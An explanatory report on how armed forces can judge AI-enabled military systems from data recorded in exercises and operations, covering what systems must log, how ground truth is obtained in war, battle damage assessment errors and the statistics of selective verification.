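# Judging military AI from data recorded in exercises and operations

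## What is fielded evidence, and why do armed forces want to use it?

Fielded evidence is data on a military system's performance that come from its ordinary use in training, exercises or operations, rather than from a dedicated test. It has become more important because armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find targets, guide drones, warn aircrews and plan operations. For example, US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System platform, during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026 (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). Such systems can log much of their input and output, and officials responsible for weapons testing want to use these logs to judge how well the AI works. Most of the published material is American, because the United States publishes more about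 its military testing than other countries do.

### From the test range to combat

A hypothetical reconnaissance drone carries a camera and an AI model that marks armoured vehicles in the video for an operator on the ground. The figures for it below are also hypothetical.

On a test range, the testers control almost everything. They position the tanks, trucks and decoys, choose the time and altitude, and can repeat a pass if cloud spoils the first one. They also have the ground truth, which is a record of what was actually there and where, established independently of the system being judged.

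In an exercise, the same drone supports a battalion that is there to train. The exercise director sets the scenario, but the opposing force moves and hides largely as it likes, and nobody will stop the exercise because the drone has collected too little data. Ground truth exists only if somebody arranged to record it, for instance by fitting the vehicles with position trackers and keeping the records.

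In combat, the enemy sets many of the conditions and tries to make them hard for the drone. The enemy also knows best where its vehicles are, while the drone's own side has only the video, its other sensors and whatever a later strike or patrol finds. The operator may notice a wrong mark by zooming in, but a tank that the model missed under a net may never be recorded. The most realistic data therefore tend to have the least control and the least ground truth, which is the central difficulty of fielded evidence.

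The United States divides formal testing into developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specification. For aircraft, it centres on safety of flight, according to *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force. Operational testing checks whether a system's intended users can carry out their mission with it. Section 139 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines it as "the field test, under realistic combat conditions" of weapons, equipment or munitions, or of their key components, to determine whether they are effective and suitable for combat use "by typical military users". The definition also covers evaluating the results.

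The law also governs who may evaluate a weapon. Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independent of the officials who develop and buy weapons, and allows the Director only to advise on developmental testing. For major programmes, Section 4171 bars a contractor's employees from helping to conduct the operational test of the contractor's own system, except to the extent that the Secretary of Defense plans for them to operate, maintain or support it in combat.

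A combat sortie is fully realistic, but it is hardly a field test in the sense of section 139, because the crew flies it to find the enemy and no independent tester chooses the conditions or defines success beforehand.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Testers judge the drone's model against ground truth by counting four kinds of outcome. Suppose 1,000 objects pass under the camera, of which 50 are armoured vehicles and the rest are trucks, tractors, wrecks and decoys.

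| What was there | Model marked it | Model did not mark it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicle | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Something else | 20 (false positives) | 930 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the model's marks that are correct, here 40 of 60, or 67 per cent. Recall is the share of the armoured vehicles present that the model found, here 40 of 50, or 80 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 97 per cent, but it means little here because a model that never marked anything would score 95 per cent. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be useless even though it would be right 99.99999 per cent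 of the time.

Raising recall usually lowers precision, because a model that marks more readily also makes more false marks. Which matters more depends on the mission. A staff searching for air-defence launchers before a raid may accept many false marks, while a unit choosing targets to strike may not. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers to decide the balance with the people who will use the system.

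Precision also depends on how common armoured vehicles are where the system is tested. If the drone moves to a district where only 5 of 1,000 objects are armoured vehicles, and the model behaves exactly as before, it still finds four-fifths of the vehicles and still mistakes about 2 per cent of the other objects for vehicles. It now marks 4 vehicles and about 21 other objects, so precision falls from 67 to 16 per cent. This effect alone will make the system look better on a range where the testers have parked plenty of tanks.

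The term "ground truth" can cause confusion because its usage varies. In the Department of Defense glossary, it means the labels on the examples in a training or test data set. Data from the field arrive without labels, so someone has to find out what the right answers were.

### Why a test before fielding covers less

An AI-enabled system is equipment or software in which an AI model does part of the work, together with its sensors, other software and users. For the drone, the system includes the camera, the radio link and the operator. Any complex weapon is hard to test, but four features of AI-enabled systems make tests before fielding less informative than they are for older equipment.

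The model has learned its behaviour from data. A gunner who knows how far a shell flies at two elevations can use ballistics to work out the distance for an elevation in between, but nobody has an equivalent theory for machine learning. The Department of Defense, on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, identifies this as the main obstacle: testers cannot safely interpolate between the points they have tested, let alone extrapolate beyond them, and small changes in the input can produce "chaotic changes" in the output. Inspecting the model helps little, because a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which generally have no plain meaning in terms of tanks or trucks.

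The light, dust, viewing angle, paint and background in a model's inputs can also combine in more ways than any test programme can cover. The National Academies call it "a certainty" that models in service will encounter conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways.

Updates are another reason to want fielded evidence. In the traditional air force sequence, a system that passes its operational test goes to the units, and testing ends when the system is later declared fully operational. This sequence makes sense only if the system in service is the one that was tested. Software can now change much faster than that sequence allows. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), Kessel Run, an air force programme that writes software for air operations centres, delivers something new every 3.3 hours on average across all its applications.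 These are ordinary software releases, but retraining a model also changes the system that was tested, so evidence about the old version may no longer apply. *The DoD’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* makes the general complaint that forces can field software faster than anyone can objectively assess it.

Performance also depends on users. An operator who accepts every mark and one who checks each against a second sensor will get different results from identical software. The Defense Science Board describes two ways trust goes wrong. Soldiers may rely on a system they do not believe in because they have nothing better, or they may believe in a system and still refuse to use it without extra controls. The Board expects training to correct both, but it also lists several programmes where operational testers found the training inadequate. With one army command-post system, for example,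 soldiers had not learned to make full use of the advanced features. Habits of this kind form over months, so a test lasting a few weeks will show only their early stages.

How much all this matters depends on the application, and the hypothetical drone is one of the easier cases. The Board judges today's testing "generally adequate" for models that recognise major combat vehicles, because the vehicles and sensors change slowly, training data exist for many environments, and testers have clear measures of success. It contrasts these models with jammers against roadside bombs, where an adapting enemy can force a change within days or hours, and with electronic warfare systems that must adapt in real time. The distinction is sensible, but the judgement about vehicle recognition assumes that the enemy does not change how its vehicles look. The Board mentions that adversaries can manipulate what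 a sensor sees, and compares this to camouflage. A model that could stay valid for years against a passive opponent may therefore become invalid much sooner if the enemy alters its vehicles' appearance.

### The official case for field data

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, studied testing at the request of Congress. In a report published in August 2024, it observed that "significant insight into the performance of a system" comes after formal testing has ended, as units discover what the system actually does, compared with its specification, and find new ways to combine it with other equipment. The Board argued that if nobody records this knowledge and connects it with the earlier test results, the chance to understand and improve the system is lost. It therefore recommended that the services collect system data and user feedback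 from training and operations, and that the Pentagon's acquisition chief set up a repository for the data.

Its model is commercial. Makers of phones, computers and cars build diagnostics into their products, monitor how they perform and use the results to improve the next version. The comparison makes the military case look somewhat stronger than it is. The National Academies observe that many commercial tools for maintaining AI models assume a constant, fast data connection, which most air force operating environments lack, especially in a crisis or conflict. The most informative data about a system would come from combat, where they are also hardest to retrieve. The Board's stated aim is mainly to improve systems continually, which is more modest than judging them and can be done with weaker data.

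The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose job is evaluation, has made a proposal that goes further. In the *Director’s Introduction* to DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2024, the acting director, Raymond O'Toole, wrote that the office could take advantage of other venues for testing, "like training, large-scale exercises, and even operations". His reasons were that dedicated operational tests alone cannot adequately cover the complexity of software and AI models, and that the workforce cannot realistically keep growing with the need for testing, which is, if anything, increasing. Only the first reason bears on the quality of the evidence. A shortage of testers explains why the office would welcome data that units produce anyway, but it does not make those data sound.

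O'Toole made the proposal conditional on programmes writing testability into their requirements early, so that systems carry the instruments to supply the data. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for the same year lists training events and joint exercises among the sources that new test policy allows for evaluating effectiveness. The policy came with the Pentagon's first manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

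The office has since widened the scope. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it will try to use data from a programme's whole life, including the operational use of "Minimum Viable Products" (early releases with just enough functions to be worth having). It will also work with industry to embed diagnostics in software. The office also defends design of experiments, the statistical practice of choosing test conditions in advance so that each trial yields as much information as possible. These two commitments can conflict, because a commander in an operation sends a drone where the enemy may be, even if the statisticians still need data on flights over empty fields at dusk.

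Simulation is the other official remedy for the limits of live testing. A simulator for the F-35 fighter let testers run scenarios with dense enemy defences that they could not complete in open-air tests. But a simulator contains only what its builders knew to put in, and the Department of Defense warns that features missing from the simulation are particularly dangerous for machine learning, which may react to details that people would ignore. DOT&E regards data from operational theatres as crucial for checking complex simulations, so more simulation increases the demand for field data.

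### Four uses, four standards of proof

"Using field data" can mean at least four things, and a record good enough for one of them may be worthless for another.

Finding faults is the least demanding use of this evidence. If the video shows the model marking a hay baler as a tank, the developers can start to correct the error without knowing how many balers the model correctly ignored. The National Academies describe self-driving systems that selectively record data when the AI and the human driver disagree. This collects errors efficiently, but an error rate computed from such recordings would probably be too high, and it would miss every case in which the driver and the AI made the same mistake.

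Monitoring a model for change requires steadier records. Its performance tends to decline as its inputs become less like its training data, because the season changes, the unit deploys elsewhere or the enemy adapts. Engineers call this drift. They typically look for it by comparing recent inputs with the training and test data, which requires no ground truth. If the drone's camera begins to show snow and the training images contained none, the difference is immediately clear. Earlier results may then no longer apply, though the difference alone doesn't show that the model has got worse. The Department of Defense points out that this monitoring may require instruments that no single mission needs, so someone has to argue for them while the system is still being designed.

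Estimating a performance rate is much harder. To calculate the drone's precision, an analyst needs to know which marks were correct in a representative sample of the model's marks. To calculate its recall, the analyst must also know about the vehicles it failed to mark, the 10 in the table, which are the cases a combat record is most likely to lack. Even a thousand hours of video will not help if nobody can establish whether there were vehicles hidden under the trees.

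The claim that an AI caused a better result requires the strongest evidence. In May 2026 Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, credited an AI tool with having "saved a lot of aircraft" in Epic Fury (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). A commander is well placed to know that crews valued the tool and that aircraft came back. But the claim is about aircraft that would have been lost without the tool, and no log records those. An excellent precision figure would not settle the matter either, since the crews might have spotted the same dangers unaided. To support the claim, an analyst would need comparable flights without the tool, against similar defences and with similar crews, or some other credible estimate of how many aircraft would otherwise have been lost.

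## What must a system record for its performance to be judged later?

A fielded system can be judged later only from data saved while it was in use. The system has to record much of this data onboard: its sensor inputs, model outputs, settings, operator actions and health. Engineers' choices of processor, storage and radio link, made years earlier, determine what it can record. Joshua Marcuse of Google, who had worked with the Pentagon, told a study committee that programme officers often build systems without a data strategy and so fail to collect much of the data that would be most useful for operational testing (National Academies, *Digital Infrastructure Needs for Operational Testing*, 2021).

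### One detection, from camera to outcome

Suppose the hypothetical drone is flying along the edge of a wood at dawn. Its model marks a tank. The operator zooms in, accepts the mark and passes the position to an artillery battery, which fires. The next day a patrol finds a burnt-out tractor. An analyst who wants to know what went wrong needs these entries:

| What to save | Entry in this case | Question that nobody can answer without it |
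|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Camera frames before, during and after the mark | Could a better model, or a person, have recognised the tractor? |
| Model output and confidence | A box around the object, "tank", 0.71 | Was the model almost certain or close to undecided? |
| Model and software version | Model 4.2, software build of 3 May | Does the version now in service still make this error? |
| Threshold and other settings | Display marks that score above 0.60 | Would a stricter setting have kept the mark off the screen? |
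| What the operator saw | Mark on screen for 9 seconds, over blurred video | Did the operator have a fair chance to catch the error? |
| What the operator did | Zoomed in, accepted after 6 seconds | Did the operator check the model or simply follow it? |
| Time and position | 05:42:07, with the drone's coordinates and the camera's direction | Which real object does the mark refer to? |
| Conditions | Ground mist, altitude 400 metres | Does the model fail everywhere, or only in mist? |
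| Later outcome | Tractor, found by a patrol the next day | Was the mark correct? |

The raw input is the most useful entry, but it takes the most storage. A person can review the saved camera frames, or an analyst can run another model on them. Nobody can search for vehicles the model missed if the system saved only the model's marks. The saved frames must be the ones the model received. A model on the drone processes the full image, while the ground station gets a compressed copy by radio. That copy may lack the detail that led the model to label a tractor as a tank.

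A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that the model attaches to each answer. Only a comparison with outcomes can show whether the scores can be read as probabilities. If they can, about seven in ten of the answers that scored 0.7 will be right.

Scores below the display threshold are also worth keeping. Suppose a real tank further along the wood scored 0.55, too low to appear on the screen. If the log holds that score, the analyst can tell that the model partly recognised the tank but the threshold hid it. The analyst can also count the extra false marks that a threshold of 0.50 would have produced. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), from the US National Security Commission on AI, recommends documenting such thresholds together with the acceptable rates of false positives and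 false negatives.

Version numbers take up almost no space, and a log without them can be badly misleading. Suppose three successive versions of the drone's model had a precision of 50, 70 and 90 per cent, and each made a third of the marks. The precision calculated from an unlabelled log would be 70 per cent, and analysts could not tell whether the updates had made the model better or worse.

An operator who does nothing after a mark appears may have rejected it, overlooked it or been watching another screen, so the software needs a way to record a rejection. The crew's own account can fill some of the gaps because it can include what they believed and intended, which no sensor records. Navy Times (2024) reported that after engagements with missiles and drones launched from Yemen, the crews of US ships and aircraft supplied a "storyboard" of events from their perspective along with radar,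 sensor and combat-system data. But people who already know how an engagement ended may remember their reasoning as clearer than it was.

The outcome is usually recorded last, by another unit. The patrol that finds the tractor has never seen the drone's log, so each mark needs an identification number that is included in both the fire mission and the patrol's report. Otherwise the analyst has to match the two by time and place, which may be impossible if several vehicles burned along the same wood.

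### Why a long log may be the wrong log

Much military equipment already produces large logs, but these were mostly designed to help find broken parts. The drone's maintenance log would hold motor temperatures, battery voltage, vibration and fault codes. It could show that the camera worked perfectly throughout a flight on which every mark was wrong.

The same deployment can supply data on both equipment health and performance. Defense One's *How the Navy is using deployed ships to improve maintenance* (2024) reports that in January 2024 the US Navy was using data from warships in the Red Sea to improve predictive maintenance, which forecasts when parts will fail. Even excellent forecasts may not show how well a ship tells a drone from an airliner. But a performance record still needs some health data, because a failing cooler in a thermal camera blurs the image, and an analyst who doesn't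 know about it may blame the model.

### Recording only when something happens

Uncompressed colour video at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and 30 frames a second takes up about 670 gigabytes an hour. Compression can reduce this to a few gigabytes but loses some detail, and a drone with several sensors may still fill its storage. Engineers therefore often save data only when something triggers the recorder. For example, the drone might keep only the latest 30 seconds of video in temporary memory. When the model marks an object, the recorder copies those 30 seconds and the next 30 to permanent storage.

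A log triggered by marks saves a great deal of space, but nobody can calculate recall from it. In the earlier example, the model marked 60 of 1,000 objects and missed 10 armoured vehicles. The log would contain the 60 marked objects, so an analyst who also has ground truth could calculate precision. It would omit the 10 missed vehicles, unless one happened to be in view close to a mark, and would look much the same if the model had missed none or 400.

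It helps somewhat if the recorder also starts when a score passes a lower threshold, when two sensors disagree or when the operator presses a button. But each of these triggers depends on the model, another sensor or a person reacting to the vehicle. The recorder must also save footage at random moments to capture vehicles that none of them detected.

Random recording gives a useful estimate of missed vehicles only after many flights. If the recorder saves a random tenth of the 940 unmarked objects, the sample will on average include one of the 10 missed vehicles, and about one time in three it will include none. The recorder must also log its sampling rate, because the analyst needs it to estimate the total, in this case by multiplying the number of missed vehicles in the sample by ten.

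### Data lost with the drone

Data stored on a memory card can be used only if the card is recovered. Suppose 100 drones each search an area that contains one armoured vehicle. Sixty return, and their cards show that 48 found the vehicle, a success rate of 80 per cent. The rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 48 per cent, if every lost drone failed, to 88 per cent, if every lost drone succeeded. It is probably below 80 per cent if air-defence vehicles shot down the drones that overlooked them.

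One-way attack drones can bias the data in the opposite direction. A drone that hits its target destroys its log, while the largely intact wrecks that troops recover come mostly from drones that missed. In either case, the unit should keep a separate list of every launch so that the analyst at least knows how many logs are missing.

A drone can send its data by radio during the flight, but the enemy can jam the link. Some attack drones carry a model that steers the final approach because the operator may lose contact by then. The transmitted record can therefore end just as the model starts steering. Jamming satellite navigation also corrupts the position, and sometimes the time, in each log entry. If the enemy transmits false navigation signals instead, the drone may log a wrong position that looks normal.

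An enemy who captures a log may also learn which vehicles the model overlooked and under what conditions. Horvitz and colleagues similarly warn that software interfaces that give access to audit trails can let an adversary work out how an algorithm behaves and attack it. Encryption reduces the risk, but a friendly unit that recovers a wreck may then need help to read the card.

### Slow links and clocks that disagree

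A destroyer has far more room for storage than a drone, but its crew still has to get the data to analysts on land. The commander of USS Mason sent about five terabytes of data on the crew's operations in the Red Sea to a navy tactics centre in California, according to USNI News' *Red Sea Combat Experience Helping Refine Surface Warfare Education, Say Navy Leaders* (2024). Sending that much data over a link that carries 10 megabits a second would take about 46 days.

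Smaller data packages can move much faster. Navy officials said in January 2025 that a ship needed only about 48 hours after an engagement to send its material, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025). By then, naval forces had used this feedback loop 55 times in 15 months to make quick updates. The National Academies found that data without priority for real-time transfer, even from test ranges on American soil, could take weeks to reach the right analysts. If a model is updated frequently, the version being judged may be out of service before the judgment arrives.

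Clocks that disagree cause subtler errors. If the drone's clock runs two seconds ahead of the ground station's, the log may show the operator accepting a mark before the model made it. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the operator had found the target unaided. A vehicle moving at 15 metres a second also covers 30 metres in those two seconds, enough for the mark to be matched to the next vehicle in a column. The usual remedy is to set all clocks from a shared source and log the remaining difference between them at regular intervals. That source is often satellite navigation, which is another reason jamming damages the record.

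### Recorders that disturb the system, and the Aegis twin

A recorder uses processor time, power and weight. Suppose a drone's camera takes 25 frames a second and the model needs all 40 milliseconds between frames. If the same processor takes another 5 milliseconds to save each frame, the model has to skip about one frame in nine. The drone then performs slightly worse than it would without the recorder. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) notes that observing software while it runs typically uses some computing capacity, and advises developers to keep that overhead low if the monitors will go into service. Crews may also distrust a recorder, which is one reason American Patriot missile batteries left so few recordings of the 1991 Gulf War.

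The US Navy avoided much of this problem on ships with the Aegis combat system, which defends against aircraft and missiles. It put a second copy of the software on separate, much smaller hardware and called it the Virtual Twin. *Weapon System Virtualization and Continuous Capability Delivery for US Navy Combat Systems* (Biehn, Clarke and colleagues) describes three trials up to 2019.

During a training exercise at sea, the twin on USS Arleigh Burke received and stored navigation data, radar tracks of aircraft and surface vessels, gun tracks and timing data from the ship's tactical network. The connection was one-way, so the twin could not disturb the software that controlled the ship's weapons.

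Sixteen months later, on USS Ralph Johnson, the Navy used a twin to try out a new algorithm for tracking surface vessels, in particular for telling small boats from waves. The twin recorded data and sent them to engineers on land, who changed the program and sent it back while the ship was still at sea. Engineers on board installed the changed program in the twin and continued collecting data. The Navy showed that it could send and receive modified programs this way in less than 24 hours.

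This is an early example of shadow running, in which software processes live data but nobody acts on its outputs. Aegis is mostly conventional software, but the same arrangement would suit an AI model. In April 2021 Seiko Okano, then the Navy's executive officer for integrated warfare systems, described a plan to send updates to ships by radio and run them on the twins "in the background". The ship could switch to an update once there was enough evidence that it worked, according to remarks quoted by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance.

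The twin has limits as a way to judge performance. A radar track is already a product of processing, so if the ship's radar never formed a track of a small boat, a record of tracks will not contain the boat. The Navy also built the twin mainly to deliver software faster, when the average Aegis software in the fleet was more than ten years old. The account by Biehn and colleagues, several of whom ran the programme, gives no error rates for the new tracker.

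In the third trial, the twin was no longer just a passive recorder, because the crew of USS Thomas Hudner used it to control radars and fire a missile at an incoming target. The hardware fitted into rugged cases that could go under a dining table, according to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships. That is small for a destroyer but too big for a small drone to carry.

### Logging decisions as well as detections

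A log of inputs and actions may not be enough to explain an error by a system that acts by itself. Suppose an uncrewed vehicle stops in front of a hedge gap that it could easily have driven through. It would stop the same way whether its laser sensor returned a false echo, the sensor worked but the software marked the gap as a wall in its internal map, or the map was right but the route planner was too cautious.

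The Pentagon's guidance for autonomous systems recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which means building in tools that log the system's sensor readings, its internal picture of its surroundings and how it reached each decision, both in testing and in operation. The Pentagon says these logs let testers distinguish coding errors from poor algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty sensors. It also acknowledges that the method is expensive, can produce more data than analysts can handle and may still not make an AI component understandable. A neural network's internal values are easy to save, but they don't explain why the system made a particular decision, such as stopping at a hedge.

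Binding rules for operational testing are more general. They define what testers should be able to find out and leave each programme to work out which entries its log needs. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires test organisations to collect the data needed to determine how well a system perceives its environment, processes the associated logic and carries out its tasks. They must also track changes to the inputs and outputs of AI components through data and model versions, and enable timely detection of drift. Each programme's test strategy also needs a monitoring plan, so that changes in the design or the environment can prompt further testing.

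The requirements a programme gives its developers are a practical place to settle what the system must record. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a presentation prepared for the Pentagon's developmental testing office, includes a checklist for checking whether those requirements specify activity logging, auditing of the model's performance and a way for users to correct the model's recommendations. The test lead goes through the checklist with the programme's managers before writing the test strategy, when adding a recorder is still fairly cheap. The requirements must also secure the government's right to read the recorded data.

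### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps, often by searching documents and operating other software. Suppose an agent summarises the air defences around a town and lists a missile battery that isn't there. The final summary looks the same whether the agent invented the battery, copied it from a mistaken report or received it from an out-of-date database.

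To tell these apart, the record must contain the user's request and any standing instructions, the documents the agent retrieved, every call it made to another program and the reply, and whatever it had kept in memory from earlier tasks. The record needs the text of each document as it stood at the time, because a link may later lead to a corrected version. It also needs the exact model version and settings, although even with these the same request may produce a different answer on a second run. If the model explained its answer, that explanation is worth keeping, but it is another output and may not describe how the model arrived at the battery.

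The U.S. Department of Defense excluded generative AI from its 2024 test manual until test procedures for it mature. The manual therefore does not yet cover language models such as the one Central Command used during Epic Fury.

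## How can anyone tell whether the system was right?

A log of the hypothetical drone's flight can show that the model marked a tank, scored it 0.71 and displayed the mark to the operator, but not that a tank was there. The score is also the model's output, so a model that confuses tractors with tanks may give its mistakes high scores. Analysts need evidence from outside the system to judge the model's answers. In a war, that evidence usually arrives late and covers only some of the answers, and it can be wrong.

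### Where ground truth comes from in a war

The delays below are rough, because they depend on weather, access and how badly somebody wants the answer.

| Source | What it can settle | Usual delay | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from the drone or another aircraft | Whether a weapon hit something, and whether it burned | Minutes to hours | Shows nothing under roofs, nets or smoke |
| Satellite or aerial images taken later | Damage to buildings, wrecks in the open | Hours to days, longer under cloud | Decoys look real; the enemy moves wrecks |
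| Intercepted communications | What the enemy believes it lost | Hours to weeks | Speakers may be misinformed or lying |
| Reports from troops or residents | What the object was and who was inside | Days to months, if anyone can get there | Wrong site, missing wreck, partisan witnesses |
| Battle damage assessment, which combines these | The official estimate of what a strike hit and achieved | A first version in hours, a reliable one often in weeks | All of the above, plus the attackers' own assumptions |

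Video is the quickest source, but analysts can easily overrate it. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a study that Congress required, cites research on American operations in Afghanistan in 2010. In 19 of 21 cases, assessments based on aerial video had missed civilian casualties that investigators on the ground later found. The figure covers only cases that ground teams investigated, so it can't be used to estimate how often strikes harmed civilians. Still, it shows that an assessor should give little weight to a video in which no casualties are visible.

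A camera cannot record what lies under a collapsed roof. American military sources were good at detecting small incidents that involved people in the open or in vehicles, but worse at detecting casualties inside buildings. A unit checking the drone's marks would probably have the same difficulty. It can easily confirm a burning tank in a field but may be unable to confirm a vehicle that the model marked inside a barn, so it will know most about the model's performance on the objects that are easiest to see.

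Sometimes there is no video. During the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, many missions competed for the same surveillance aircraft. The staff who assessed civilian casualties often had the most trouble finding video of strikes made in self-defence. Hurried crews also seem most likely to misidentify something in these strikes.

Investigators can establish far more by inspecting the site on the ground. After a coalition air strike in west Mosul killed 101 civilians sheltering at the bottom of a building, investigators inspected the site twice. Such visits were rare in that campaign because the United States had few troops there to inspect sites and protect the inspectors. The enemy may also tow away a wrecked vehicle before a patrol arrives, and residents may not know which of several strikes hit it.

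Intercepted communications can reveal losses that no camera recorded, but the speakers may not know how much damage was done, or may be hiding it from their superiors. After the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, intercepted Iranian messages suggested that the damage was less devastating than expected. Just Security's *What Counts as a Win?* describes the messages as one more piece of ambiguous evidence that did not settle the dispute over the damage.

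Somebody also has to match the evidence to the right detection. In the campaign against the Islamic State, units typed some strikes into the log by hand. When a new system replaced the one that stored strike video, an official had to fly to another country to fetch a copy of the database. McNerney and colleagues report that a team of ten reconstructed three days of strikes to find out whether a coalition bomb had hit one building in Iraq. No force is likely to make that effort for each of a thousand routine detections.

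### Errors in battle damage assessment

Analysts assessing battle damage try to establish what physical damage a strike did, whether the target can still function, and how the loss affects the enemy's wider system. A photograph of a collapsed building shows only the physical damage. It is evidence that the bomb was accurate, but it doesn't prove that the AI identified the building correctly, because a guided bomb would also destroy a wrongly identified building. Confirming that the strike hit the right building, or who was inside, often takes weeks.

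Early counts of destroyed equipment tend to be too high when they rely on the attackers' own reports. In the 1991 Gulf War, US Central Command used pilots' reports to estimate that air strikes had eliminated nearly half of Iraq's elite armoured divisions before the ground war began. CIA analysts saw far less damage in satellite images, and the ground campaign showed that many of the tanks still worked. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO pilots believed they had destroyed more than 120 Serbian tanks, and video from their aircraft seemed to confirm it. Months later, a NATO team on the ground confirmed hits on 93 tanks and the complete destruction of 26, according to Just Security. Serbian forces had used decoys and moved equipment at night.

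None of the Kosovo numbers measures how often targets were correctly identified. A strike could fail to destroy a correctly identified tank, or destroy a decoy that had been mistaken for one. To score an AI model's identifications, the ground team would have to record what each object was as well as its condition.

Assessors can also treat a lack of evidence as evidence that nothing happened. The Pentagon says it accepts a report of civilian casualties if they "more likely than not" occurred. But McNerney and colleagues found that, for strikes on buildings, assessors often demanded positive proof from military sources, which were poorly placed to supply it. On 20 March 2017, American forces bombed a school in Raqqa, Syria, that they believed Islamic State fighters were using. The military had no video evidence of civilian casualties and declared reports of them not credible. It acknowledged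 the casualties only after civilian organisations supplied evidence from the ground, according to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022). The US Army had made a similar inference in 1991, when it counted some Patriot missile engagements as successes because nobody had found damage on the ground.

Reports from outside the military accounted for 58 per cent of the civilian casualties that the Department of Defense identified from 2015 to 2017. A force that judged its AI only from its own records would therefore probably miss many of the worst errors.

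### Checking only the detections somebody acted on

Armed forces rarely send a patrol or use a satellite image to check a detection that nobody used. The result is selective verification, in which they check only some outputs and the selection is related to whether those outputs are correct. Suppose the drone's unit logs 1,000 detections in a month. It checks the 200 that operators acted on and finds 180 correct, an apparent precision of 90 per cent.

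Operators presumably acted on the clearest detections, so the other 800 are probably worse. If 60 per cent of those are correct, that adds 480 correct detections to the 180, for a precision of 66 per cent. But the 60 per cent is a guess. Without an assumption about the unchecked detections, precision could be anywhere from 18 per cent, if none of the 800 is correct, to 98 per cent, if all of them are. Better evidence about the 200 will not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the 800.

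Checking a random sample of the 800 narrows it quickly. The table assumes that 60 per cent of each sample is correct.

| Unchecked detections sampled | Correct in the sample | Possible range for overall precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 18 to 98 per cent |
| 25 | 15 | 51 to 81 per cent |
| 100 | 60 | 59 to 73 per cent |
| 400 | 240 | 63 to 69 per cent |

The true precision must lie within the first range. The others are 95 per cent confidence intervals, so if analysts repeated the sampling many times, about 95 per cent of such ranges would contain the true precision.

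The calculation also assumes that someone can find out whether each detection in the sample was correct. Suppose the unit samples 100 detections, but in 30 cases the object has gone before anyone looks. If 42 of the other 70 are correct, the share of correct detections in the sample is between 42 and 72 per cent. Overall precision is then between 52 and 76 per cent, even before allowing for sampling error. Replacing the 30 with detections that are easier to check would bring back the original bias.

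The unit must also check both groups to the same standard. If patrols inspect the detections that led to strikes but someone only glances at old video for the rest, the results are not comparable. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes this problem in a study of scans for blood clots in the lung. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 received the standard confirming test, and the researchers had to judge the other 74 by different evidence.

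Analysts could instead try to correct the bias by calculation, assuming that unchecked detections are right as often as checked ones with the same confidence score. This works only if operators chose what to act on using the score or other information in the log. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a decision-maker, such as a judge, may see information that the record lacks. Similarly, an operator may have just heard about tanks over the radio, which the log would not show.

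A better use of the log is to decide where to sample. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), a study of rooftop solar panels, describes the standard way to deal with errors in maps made from satellite images. Analysts divide the map into groups, check a sample from each, and use the errors they find to correct the total. The drone's unit could sample separately from woodland and open ground, so that the rarer terrain gets enough checks.

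Even a good random sample gives little information about rare, disastrous errors. If none of 100 sampled detections is an ambulance, there could still be as many as 22 ambulances among the 800, at the same 95 per cent confidence level. *Hidden Tails* (2026), a statistical paper on the worst outcomes under selective checking, likewise finds that the data are compatible with a range of risks. It also shows how to rank further checks by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to the resources it requires.

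Some detections can never be checked because the strike destroyed the evidence. Doctors who predict recovery from brain injury face a similar problem, because the treatment decision determines whether anyone sees how the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores predictions separately for the two kinds of case, using the actual outcome when it is known and experts' guesses otherwise. A military analyst could do the same, provided that the report to the commander lists the two scores separately.

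### Estimating what the system missed

Recall is harder to measure than precision, because nobody has a list of the vehicles that the model missed.

Medicine has the same problem with screening tests. Doctors call a test's recall its sensitivity. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91 per cent.

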